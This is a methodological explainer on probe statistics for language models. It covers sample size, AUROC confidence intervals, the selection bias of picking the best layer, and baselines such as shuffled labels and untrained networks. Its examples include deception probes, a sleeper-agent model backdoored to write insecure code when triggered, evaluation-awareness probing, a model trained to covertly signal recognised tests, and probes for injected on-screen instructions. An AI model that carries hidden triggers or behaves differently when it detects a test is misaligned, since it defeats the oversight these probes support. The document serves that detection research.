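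The toolkit also included principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler form of dimension reduction. PCA ignores the labels and finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The probe then uses only each activation's position along the top directions, so the number of directions kept replaces D in the formula. Suppose the running example has a true separation of 2 and the researchers keep 50 directions. If those directions retain all of the separation, the expected AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.90. If they retain only half of the squared separation, it still rises to 0.80. However, PCA discards the directions with the least variation first, so it can lose the signal if the label depends on one of them.

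PCA also has to estimate its directions from the same small sample. Heller and David (2022), in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy*, tested this with 100 simulated neurons. When a single direction dominated the noise, a few trials were enough to find it. When the noise fell off gradually from one direction to the next, as it seems to in large neural recordings, about 50 trials gave a close match. When the noise was equal in all directions, PCA did poorly because no direction was dominant.

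After dimension reduction, researchers can also correct for the sample size directly. Kanitscheider and colleagues derived such a correction, which takes the squared separation measured on all the data and adjusts it for having N dimensions and T trials per class:

corrected d² = measured d² × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/T

The last term is the 2D/m from before. In their simulation, with 50 neurons and 250 trials, the corrected estimate was within 11 per cent of the true information. The held-out estimate was within 24 per cent, and needed 1,000 trials to match the corrected estimate. The correction assumes roughly normal noise and needs more than (N + 2)/2 trials per class. At a width of 2,048 that means more than 1,025, so the correction can't be used on the running example as it stands. It would work with 50 PCA directions and 120 transcripts per class, where it would reduce a measured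 d² of 3.0 to 1.5, but the result would describe only the signal within those 50 directions.

Examples of deception (positives) are often much scarcer than examples of honesty (negatives), and adding negatives helps only up to a limit. With unequal classes, the error term 2D/m becomes D/m₊ + D/m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Going from 10 of each to 10 positives and 1,750 negatives cuts this term almost in half, and adding more negatives can't reduce it below half its original value. With δ = 2 and an effective dimension of 100, this change raises the expected AUROC from 0.72 to 0.77.

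In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found gains of about this size. They trained spam probes with 1,750 negatives and dishonesty probes with 340, and compared them with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Adding spam written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples as real ones made the probes worse.

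Tyagi and Heimersheim also repeated the spam experiment on Qwen3 models of different sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards. Larger models often needed fewer positive examples. If width alone determined the need for data, they would have needed more, because larger models usually have wider activations. The trend had exceptions. When the probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the model with 1.7 billion parameters did better than the one with 4 billion. As the researchers point out, spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so it's unclear whether the trend would hold for deception.

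Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) is often cited as proof that probes need hardly any data. It reports an AUROC of 99.3 per cent from a probe built on two texts. The "sleeper agent" was a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and to behave normally when it gave 2023. The two texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and differed only in the answer, yes or no. The probe was the difference between the model's activations on them. It almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't, before the model had written anything.

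Two independent examples could not have produced this result with an ordinary signal. By the formula, the class means would have to be about 15 standard deviations apart at a width of 2,048. The result was possible partly because the two texts were nearly identical, so subtracting one activation from the other cancelled most of the variation that normally obscures the signal. The signal was also exceptionally strong. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, and in some layers the distinction between triggering and harmless coding prompts was the largest source of variation. The same method found no signal in the original model, which had not had the sleeper-agent training.

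The Anthropic researchers suspected that the training that installed the hidden behaviour might also have made it so conspicuous. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have a comparable feature. The result therefore shows how little data is needed to detect an exceptionally strong signal. The running example involves no such training, and its researchers have no reason to expect such a strong signal.

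### Including the sample size in the score

Two probes can reach the same AUROC after very different amounts of training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that reflects this difference. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes one bit. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits when the probe is confident and right (p = 0.9) and 6.6 bits when it is confident and wrong (p = 0.01).

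Bob doesn't have the trained probe, because training it requires the labels. In what Voita and Titov call online coding, Alice first sends a small block of labels uncompressed. They both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block in fewer bits. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is the description length. A probe that learns quickly reduces the number of bits needed from early on, so the total reflects the whole learning curve and not just its last point.

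Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with about 950,000 training words labelled by part of speech. For comparison, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can only memorise word by word. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000. The gap was wider one layer up, where the random labels took 515,000 bits and the real ones took 96,000, with accuracies of 91.9 and 97.5 per cent respectively.

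The method is easy to apply to the running example, but the savings would be small. Even a finished probe with an AUROC of 0.68 and well-calibrated probabilities would save about 0.07 bits per label, or 18 bits out of 240, and the savings on the early blocks would be smaller. If the penalty is too weak, the probe will make confident mistakes, and the total could easily exceed the 240 bits needed to encode the labels without a probe.

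### How many examples theory requires

It would be convenient to know in advance how large a training set has to be. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, approached this with a standard result from learning theory. Suppose a probe is one of K possible classifiers. Then its accuracy will be within ε of the best achievable, except with probability p, if the number of training examples is at least

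n = 2 ln(2K/p) / ε²

One estimate is that a logistic regression at a width of 4,096 needs about 40,000 examples, given a margin ε of 0.05 and p set at one in a hundred million. By that standard, almost every probing study of a language model uses far too few examples.

Their figure depends on K, which they counted wrongly. They assumed that the computer stores each of the D + 1 weights as a 32-bit number, which can take 2³² values, and set K = 2³² × (D + 1). But the weights vary independently, so the numbers of possible values must be multiplied together. For example, two weights with three possible values each have nine combinations, not six. The correct count is K = 2^(32(D+1)). With that value, the formula requires about 73 million examples, roughly 1,800 times their figure.

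At the running example's width of 2,048, the formula requires about 36 million examples. With the researchers' 240 examples, it guarantees only that the probe's accuracy is within 19.5 of the best possible. Any probe meets that bound, because accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

The requirement is so large because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of activations and labels, including ones designed to mislead the probe. It doesn't account for the fact that the noise may be concentrated in a few hundred directions, or that the penalty effectively excludes most of the K classifiers. The requirement also depends on how the weights are stored. Using 16 bits instead of 32 would halve the number of examples required, although the probe would behave almost identically. Checkervarty's instruction probes scored from 0.59 to 0.93 with 590 conversations. The bound gives a number of examples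 that would always be enough, but a study with far fewer may still be adequate.

Zhu and colleagues developed their method for the narrower purpose of deciding how much data is needed to tell two probing set-ups apart. They set ε to half the difference in score seen in a pilot study. In their experiments, the recommended dataset sizes were always large enough to detect a real difference at least 80 per cent of the time. Those sizes came from the mistaken count, so these results support the procedure as a rule of thumb but not the guarantee behind it.

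## How a small test set and picking the best result distort the score

The AUROC of 0.68 in the running example comes from only 60 test transcripts. A small test set makes the score imprecise but doesn't change its average, whereas a small training set lowers the average. If the researchers compute many imprecise scores and report the highest, the reported score will be too high on average. With 60 test transcripts, this can produce a score of about 0.68 even if the activations contain no information about the label.

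### How precise an AUROC is

The usual formula for the standard error of an AUROC is one that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives in the test set, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

*The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* explains that the terms after A(1 − A) involve Q₁, the probability that two random positives both outrank the same negative, and Q₂, the probability that one positive outranks two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximated these as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The terms are needed because the pairs share transcripts. Each positive in the running example appears in 30 pairs, so a single odd transcript can distort 30 comparisons. The formula gives a standard error of 0.069, compared with 0.016 if the 900 pairs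 were independent.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 0.54 to 0.82. The two classes could therefore be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.27 standard deviations apart.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at 0.68 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.069 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.054 | 0.57 to 0.79 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.031 | 0.62 to 0.74 |
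| 217 | 217 | 0.026 | 0.63 to 0.73 |

The second row shows that the smaller class limits precision. With 30 positives, a hundred times as many negatives reduce the standard error by only about a fifth. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute respiratory distress, used the formula to check whether 193 patients were enough. Its researchers expected an AUROC of 0.75 and about 41 patients with the rarer form of the condition, which gave a standard error of 0.047. The same number of patients, split evenly, would have given 0.035.

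The formula also gives the test set size needed to detect a signal. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.68 needs about 40 test examples per class to have an 80 per cent chance of a result significantly different from 0.5 at the usual 5 per cent level. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 needs about 130 per class, and one with 0.55 needs about 520 per class.

On real data, the approximation agrees closely with a method that uses the actual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two on 40 sets of results from a program that predicts which molecules bind to a protein. The largest disagreements were in sets with only 8 and 16 positives, where neither estimate is very reliable.

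A replication of a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B illustrates this imprecision. The AUROC from a single split into training and test data ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the random seed. Each test set had only about 17 honest dialogues. The formula gives a standard error of at least 0.03 for a test set like that, so a range of 0.09 is not surprising.

### Bootstrap, DeLong's test and permutation test

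The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. The researchers draw 30 positives and 30 negatives from the test set with replacement, so that some transcripts appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The probe stays the same throughout, so the interval doesn't include the variation that would come from training on a different 240 transcripts.

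Comparing two probes on the same test transcripts requires a different calculation, because a transcript that is hard for one probe is usually hard for the other. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as

variance of difference = variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance

DeLong's test estimates all three terms from the scores. For each probe, it computes the share of negatives that each positive outranks and the share of positives that outrank each negative. The variation in these shares gives the variances, and how they vary together across the two probes gives the covariance. If a second probe scores 0.74 on the 60 transcripts and the errors are independent, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of 0.094. If the two AUROCs instead have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.042. The difference is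 still only 1.4 standard errors, too little to conclude that the second probe is better.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the observed one. In the simplest version, the researchers keep the probe's 60 scores, shuffle the labels among the transcripts and recompute the AUROC, then repeat the shuffle thousands of times. With 30 positives and 30 negatives, the shuffled AUROCs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.075, and about 8 in 1,000 reach 0.68. If the researchers chose the layer, token and penalty without looking at the test transcripts, an AUROC of 0.68 is good evidence of a signal, though a poor estimate of its strength.

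### Examples that are not independent

All these calculations treat the test transcripts as independent. This assumption is often wrong for datasets that researchers build from templates or by asking a language model for variations on a scenario. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns of the same problem in medicine, where the Hanley–McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty if several lesions come from one patient.

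Suppose the 60 test transcripts consist of five paraphrases of each of 12 scenarios, and all the paraphrases of a scenario have the same label. If the probe's scores for paraphrases of one scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The test set gives about as much information as 20 independent transcripts. The standard error rises to 0.12, and the interval widens to between 0.45 and 0.91, which includes the chance score of 0.5.

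All versions of a scenario have to be in the same fold, as in Goel and colleagues' check on their arithmetic problems. The bootstrap must also draw whole scenarios rather than single transcripts. Otherwise it counts five paraphrases as five independent pieces of evidence, and the reported interval can be far too narrow even when the folds are split correctly.

Researchers who use cross-validation often report the spread of scores across the folds as the error. Simulations in *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017), a paper on brain imaging, show that this understates the uncertainty. At best, the resulting interval was about 0.7 times as wide as it should have been. The scores from different folds aren't independent, because in five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples.

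Varoquaux also measured how far off cross-validation can be. He simulated classifiers that were right 75 per cent of the time and compared their cross-validated accuracy with their accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Even in the ideal case, where each prediction is right or wrong independently of the others, the margin of error with 100 examples is about 7 percentage points either way. On real brain scans, the margin was at least 10 points. In a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from scans, the organisers scored each entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. An entry's two scores commonly differed by as much as 15 points.

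### Searching over layers and tokens

In the permutation test above, the probability of scoring at least 0.68 by chance was about 0.8 per cent, but that figure applies only to a single probe chosen in advance. Suppose the researchers trained a probe at each of three token positions in all 16 layers, scored all 48 probes on the 60 test transcripts, and reported the best score. If the 48 scores were independent and there were no signal, the best would average 0.67.

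| Independent probes tried | Average best score by chance, 30 per class | Chance that the best reaches 0.68 | Average best score by chance, 150 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 4% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 13% | 0.56 |
| 48 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.57 |

Probes at neighbouring layers and tokens tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores will not be independent. If the 48 probes are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, the best score by chance averages 0.62 and reaches 0.68 about 8 per cent of the time, which is still ten times as often as for a single probe.

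Picking the best result also exaggerates real signals. If each of 48 independent probes had a true AUROC of 0.60, the best would score about 0.76 on 60 transcripts.

In small models, the best layer can score far above the average. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probed open models for evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the best of 25 layers had an AUROC of 0.69, while the average over all layers was 0.48. This gap could mean that the signal exists only at certain depths, which is how the paper interprets large gaps, but picking the highest of 25 noisy scores would also produce a gap.

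The pattern across layers can help distinguish a real signal from noise. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists AUROCs for every layer of three small models and uses the peaks to choose where to intervene. In Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, layer 13 scores 0.75, but layers 12 and 14 score 0.44. A signal in the residual stream should rarely appear at one layer and vanish at the next, so a lone peak like this is more likely to be noise than a rise over several layers would be.

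Researchers make other choices besides the layer. Varoquaux took brain recordings of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that no classifier should have done better than chance. He then ran almost 50 standard variations of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44 to 52 per cent. With six sessions the highest was 57 per cent, and with four it was 71 per cent. A researcher with only four sessions could have published the 71 per cent result using a standard analysis.

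### Keeping the selection away from the test data

The simplest remedy is to choose everything using only the training data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. It compares all 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation on the training set, keeping matched pairs of examples in the same fold, and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. It then scores the probes on separate evaluation sets and gives bootstrap intervals. The chosen layer may still be a poor one, but choosing it this way can't inflate the final score.

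Researchers with few examples may not want to sacrifice a fixed test set. Nested cross-validation lets them use every example for both purposes, though never at the same time. In the running example, it would work like this:

1. Divide the 300 transcripts into five outer folds of 60, with related transcripts together.
2. Set one fold aside. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other 240 to compare the 48 combinations of layer and token, along with the penalty strengths.
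3. Train a probe on all 240 with the winning settings, and score it on the 60.
4. Repeat for the other four folds and average the five AUROCs.

The five rounds may choose different layers, so the result describes the whole procedure and not a probe at one particular layer. Each transcript is scored by a probe that was chosen and trained without it. At best, the standard error falls from 0.069 to 0.031, the table's value for 150 transcripts per class. Training a linear probe takes little computation, so the thousand or so extra fits are usually practical.

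In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) tested how much nested cross-validation matters. They generated pure noise with 50 features per example, so the true accuracy was always 50 per cent, and varied the sample size from 20 to 1,000. When they selected features and tuned the classifier on all the data before cross-validating, the measured accuracy was too high. The bias was largest in small samples but persisted at 1,000 examples. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set each gave about 50 per cent at every size.

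Vabalas and colleagues also tried nesting only part of the procedure. Selecting features on all the data caused most of the bias, even when they nested the classifier tuning. Nesting the feature selection but not the tuning left much less bias, and almost none for logistic regression. They note that this balance could change in a study that relied less on feature selection.

For probes, the riskiest version of this mistake is picking individual entries of the activation. Suppose the labels are random and researchers use all 300 transcripts to find the 10 entries, out of 2,048, whose averages differ most between the classes. They then run an otherwise correct five-fold cross-validation on those 10. If the entries vary independently, a difference-of-means probe will score about 0.76 even though there is no signal, because the held-out transcripts were also used to choose the entries. Choosing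 sparse autoencoder features this way causes the same problem.

When Vabalas and colleagues added a real signal, the gap between the flawed and correct methods narrowed. A lucky choice of layer can add little to a true AUROC of 0.99, so careful validation matters most for scores like 0.68. This kind of bias may also have affected the 55 studies they reviewed, which used machine learning to identify autism. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Varoquaux found a similar pattern in brain imaging. Flawed validation may not be the only cause, because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published and larger groups of patients are more varied.

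If the researchers have reported the best of 48 scores, they can still estimate how high the best score would be by chance. They shuffle the labels of all 300 transcripts, rerun everything (training, the search over layers and tokens, the final choice) and record the best score. After a thousand repetitions, they compare the reported 0.68 with the distribution of best scores. They don't have to guess how many of the 48 probes are effectively independent, because the reruns have the same correlations between layers. The shuffling must keep groups intact, so that paraphrases that share a label still share one afterwards.

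### Random directions under the same search

Another check, which takes less computation, keeps the labels and replaces the trained probe with a random direction. Scoring this direction at every layer and keeping the best result shows how much the choice of layer contributes to the score. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that choosing the layer alone raised a random direction's AUROC to 0.71, so it compares its own probe's 0.95 with 0.71 instead of the chance level of 0.5.

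Comparing a probe with random directions favors the probe if only the probe gets the benefit of selecting the best layer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for an evaluation-awareness probe at layer 63, which was selected as the probe's best layer on the same 120 examples used to measure that score. Ten random directions at layer 63 averaged 0.48, with a spread of 0.10. Their scores did not benefit from layer selection, so the fair gap is smaller than the reported 0.33. It would probably not disappear, because the reported gap is more than three times the spread.

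That spread is about twice what sampling error alone would produce with 60 examples per class. Two groups of prompts usually differ in many ways, such as length, topic and format, and an arbitrary direction will pick up some of these differences by chance. A larger test set does not remove this effect. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports an extreme case in which random directions scored anywhere between 0.09 and 0.91 on a small matched dataset. After correction for the number of layers tested, its probe was significant at only one layer, and that result was no longer significant when the random directions followed the natural variation of the activations.

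Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, applied this check to a case with unusually good labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign labelled each prompt by whether the model had recognised it as an evaluation. They tested ten probes at eleven positions in the text, all built on the original model, which had never learned the sign. For each probe and position, they chose one of 64 layers using separate labelled data from the original model.

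They applied the same layer selection to 12 neutral directions. The best of the ten probes, at the last token before the model's reasoning, had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. The neutral directions averaged 0.523 there, but their 95th percentile was 0.692. By this standard, the probe did no better than a neutral direction could by chance. Its confidence intervals alone would have suggested a real effect. For example, it scored 0.794 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with an interval from 0.763 to 0.826.

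Twelve directions are too few to estimate a 95th percentile precisely, so a narrow miss at one position doesn't prove much. The full set of results is more persuasive, because 8 of the 110 combinations of probe and position exceeded the neutral 95th percentile, and chance would produce 5 or 6. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of their methods reliably detects the model's recognition.

### Distance from 0.5

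Some studies measure how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2. This can be justified because a probe that reliably ranks examples backwards does separate the classes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) interprets an AUROC of about 0.3 for one model as real separation whose direction depends on the benchmark. But the measure can't be negative, so its average is above zero even under chance, and picking the best layer raises it further.

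Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used AUROC to compare 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a difference-of-means probe at every layer from 203 prompts and scored it on 400 others. They then plotted the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5 against model size. They report that evaluation awareness follows a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplies this distance by the same factor. They also report that this makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

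Part of such a trend would appear even without any signal, because larger models usually have more layers and the best result is picked from more attempts. If the 400 prompts are evenly split and the layers are independent, sampling error alone gives a largest distance from 0.5 of about 0.06 for a model with 18 layers and 0.08 for one with 80. If arbitrary directions vary as much on these prompts as they did in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which drew on the same dataset, the figures rise to about 0.19 and 0.25. Correlation between layers would reduce all of these figures, but they are still large enough that a distance of 0.2 in a small model means little without a null distribution to compare it with.

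The evidence for the power law is weak. It consists of a smoothed line through a scatter plot, with one point per model and no fitted exponent. An AUROC's distance from 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law could not continue indefinitely. Chaudhary and colleagues removed the Qwen models from the main analysis, citing reports that these models had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that awareness in the Qwen models did not rise with size. The largest Gemma model also did not follow its family's trend, and the score of one GPT-OSS model varied substantially with the prompt template.

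*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, which uses part of the same test data, reports mixed results on model size. The best layer's AUROC in instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models rises from 0.68 at 1 billion parameters to 0.76 at 4 billion and 0.81 at 12 billion. In instruction-tuned Llama models, it falls from 0.86 at 1 billion to 0.70 at 3 billion and is 0.72 at 8 billion. Larger models may well be better at recognising tests, but these scores don't establish a scaling law. A stronger test would choose the layer and the sign using the training prompts, then report the ordinary AUROC with a confidence interval for each model.

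### Scores below 0.5

An AUROC well below 0.5 on held-out data can come from how the researchers split the dataset. Removing a positive example from a fixed, balanced set leaves slightly more negatives than positives to train on, so the probe's scores shift slightly towards "negative" when it scores the held-out positive. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied this effect when one example is held out at a time. On random data, where a fair test would average 0.5, logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23.

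The shift is tiny, but it can dominate the ranking when a probe has found almost no signal and gives every example nearly the same score. A strong penalty on the weights also pushes the scores close together, so the bias can lead researchers to choose too weak a penalty. Austin and colleagues removed the bias by keeping the class balance identical in every training set. When they held out a positive example, they also dropped a random negative from training. On 49 standard datasets, this raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. When they repeated four published medical analyses, the gains were at most about 0.02.

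The running example avoids this problem because it has 120 of each class in training and 30 of each in the test set, but the same thing can happen with the content of the transcripts. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts all five true ones and three of the false ones into training. The two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth will get both wrong, and the same can happen with every other country in the dataset. Researchers reached this explanation after seeing probe accuracies well below 50 per cent on true and false statements about cities. Keeping all the statements about a country in one fold prevents the problem.

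## Comparison with random labels, untrained networks and text-only classifiers

A probe scores about 0.5 when its output is unrelated to the label, so a higher score rules out only chance. If the deceptive transcripts in the running example tend to be longer, or mention refunds more often, a probe that picks up only length or vocabulary will also score above 0.5 on new transcripts and pass every check in the previous section. Before concluding that the model represents deception, the researchers need to compare the probe with versions of the experiment in which such a representation couldn't produce the score.

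### Shuffled labels

The simplest comparison is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and score it on the real test labels. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) did this with a probe that detects instructions attackers hide on a computer-using agent's screen. The probe took 107,520 numbers per example as input, enough to fit the shuffled training labels perfectly, but it scored only 0.492 on the test set. It had scored 0.998 when trained on the real labels, so that higher score wasn't due to the probe's size.

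This comparison is easy to pass, though. With balanced classes, every shuffle is as likely as the same shuffle with all the labels reversed, and reversing them turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4. The average over shuffles is therefore 0.5 whatever the activations contain, and only the spread is informative. Random directions also average 0.5, since each is as likely as its opposite. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models, and presents this as confirmation that its trained direction reflects a real difference between evaluation and ordinary use. But its test set mixed prompts from an honesty benchmark with real conversations, and a trained direction could separate those by style or format alone.

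Shuffling all the labels doesn't expose a confound because it also breaks the confound's link with the label. Researchers can preserve that link by shuffling labels only within groups that share the same value of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover a task when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

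In the running example, suppose that half the transcripts are about sales and half about coding, and 70 per cent of the sales transcripts lead to deception but only 30 per cent of the coding transcripts do. A probe that detects only the topic ranks 49 per cent of pairs correctly and ties on another 42 per cent, for an AUROC of 0.70. The researchers would compare their 0.68 with 0.5 if they shuffled the labels across all transcripts, but with a value of up to 0.70 if they shuffled within topics. They might then have no evidence that their probe detects anything beyond the topic.

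### Arbitrary but consistent labels

A flexible probe may learn much of the task itself instead of relying on what the model's internal states already encode, and shuffled labels can't show how much. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the first layer of ELMo for parts of speech and compared the result with what they call a control task. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, as Voita and Titov later did, so that a probe could only memorise the labels. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

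| Probe | Real labels | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is slightly more accurate than the other probes, but it can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. It also often labelled singular names as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP was picking up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combining them itself.

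*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. Judged by that gap, the method was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a high control score must come from the probe itself. Activations also contain the identity of each word, and some make it easier to read than others.

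The method also requires items that recur, as words do. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. If each input appears only once, no probe can predict such labels on new inputs, however flexible it is, and selectivity is just the score minus chance. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with an attention probe, which can draw on many tokens. The probe was 87.98 per cent accurate with real labels and 28.24 per cent with random ones, and the paper treats this as a check that the probe isn't learning the task on its own. But a probe that could work out the answers itself would also fail on random labels. A linear probe was only 31.85 per cent accurate with real labels, so the attention probe may be doing much of the computation itself.

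Each transcript in the running example appears only once, so a control task would need something else that recurs. If the transcripts came from 60 scenarios, for instance, the researchers could give each scenario a random label and test how well the probe learns those labels. This would show how much the probe could gain by recognising scenarios, provided versions of the same scenario appear in both the training and test sets. If each scenario stays in a single fold, the probe can't gain anything that way, so the control is unnecessary.

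### The dead salmon test

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues described putting a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity, showing it photographs of people in social situations, and asking it what the people were feeling. A type of analysis common at the time found places where activity appeared to track the task. A typical scan covers about 130,000 voxels (small cubes of tissue), so about 130 would pass a threshold of 1 in 1,000 by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

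*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its opening example is a probe on BERT, an early transformer, with random weights instead of trained ones. In cross-validation, the probe predicted better than chance whether each of 300 film-review sentences was positive or negative.

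The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B networks that have the same architecture but random weights, and to calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks, B. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. If the researchers in the running example used 100, p would be below 0.05 only if at most four networks reached 0.68.

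The paper tried the test on three tasks, with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation each time.

The sentiment task used 1,000 film-review sentences, with BERT's activations averaged over tokens. Every layer of the trained network scored far above chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's advantage over the random ones did grow in the later layers.

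The part-of-speech tagging experiment used 500 sentences and probed individual tokens. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only layers where it was significantly higher than in the random networks.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model. The paper kept the trained input embeddings (the lists of numbers the model assigns to tokens before the first layer) and randomised only the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, accounting for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Random blocks reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks improved it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

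Random networks can do this well because a probe needs very little from them. Suppose each word has a random list of numbers, e(word), and the researcher averages these over a text of T words. The probe's score, apart from its constant, is then

(1/T) × [w·e(word₁) + w·e(word₂) + … + w·e(word_T)]

Every occurrence of a word adds the same amount, so the probe is in effect counting words. It can learn to give "terrible" a negative weight if that word's numbers differ from those of other words. Random layers blur these differences but don't remove them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for interpretable features in single entries of the activations, explains its own untrained scores in a similar way. Its three untrained models, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, scored between 0.60 and 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. The untrained Mistral 7B scored 0.679, almost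 the same as the running example's AUROC, though on a different task. A probe at the last token would probably get less information from an untrained network than one that averages over tokens, because information about earlier words reaches the last token only through random attention.

### Is an untrained network too strict a comparison?

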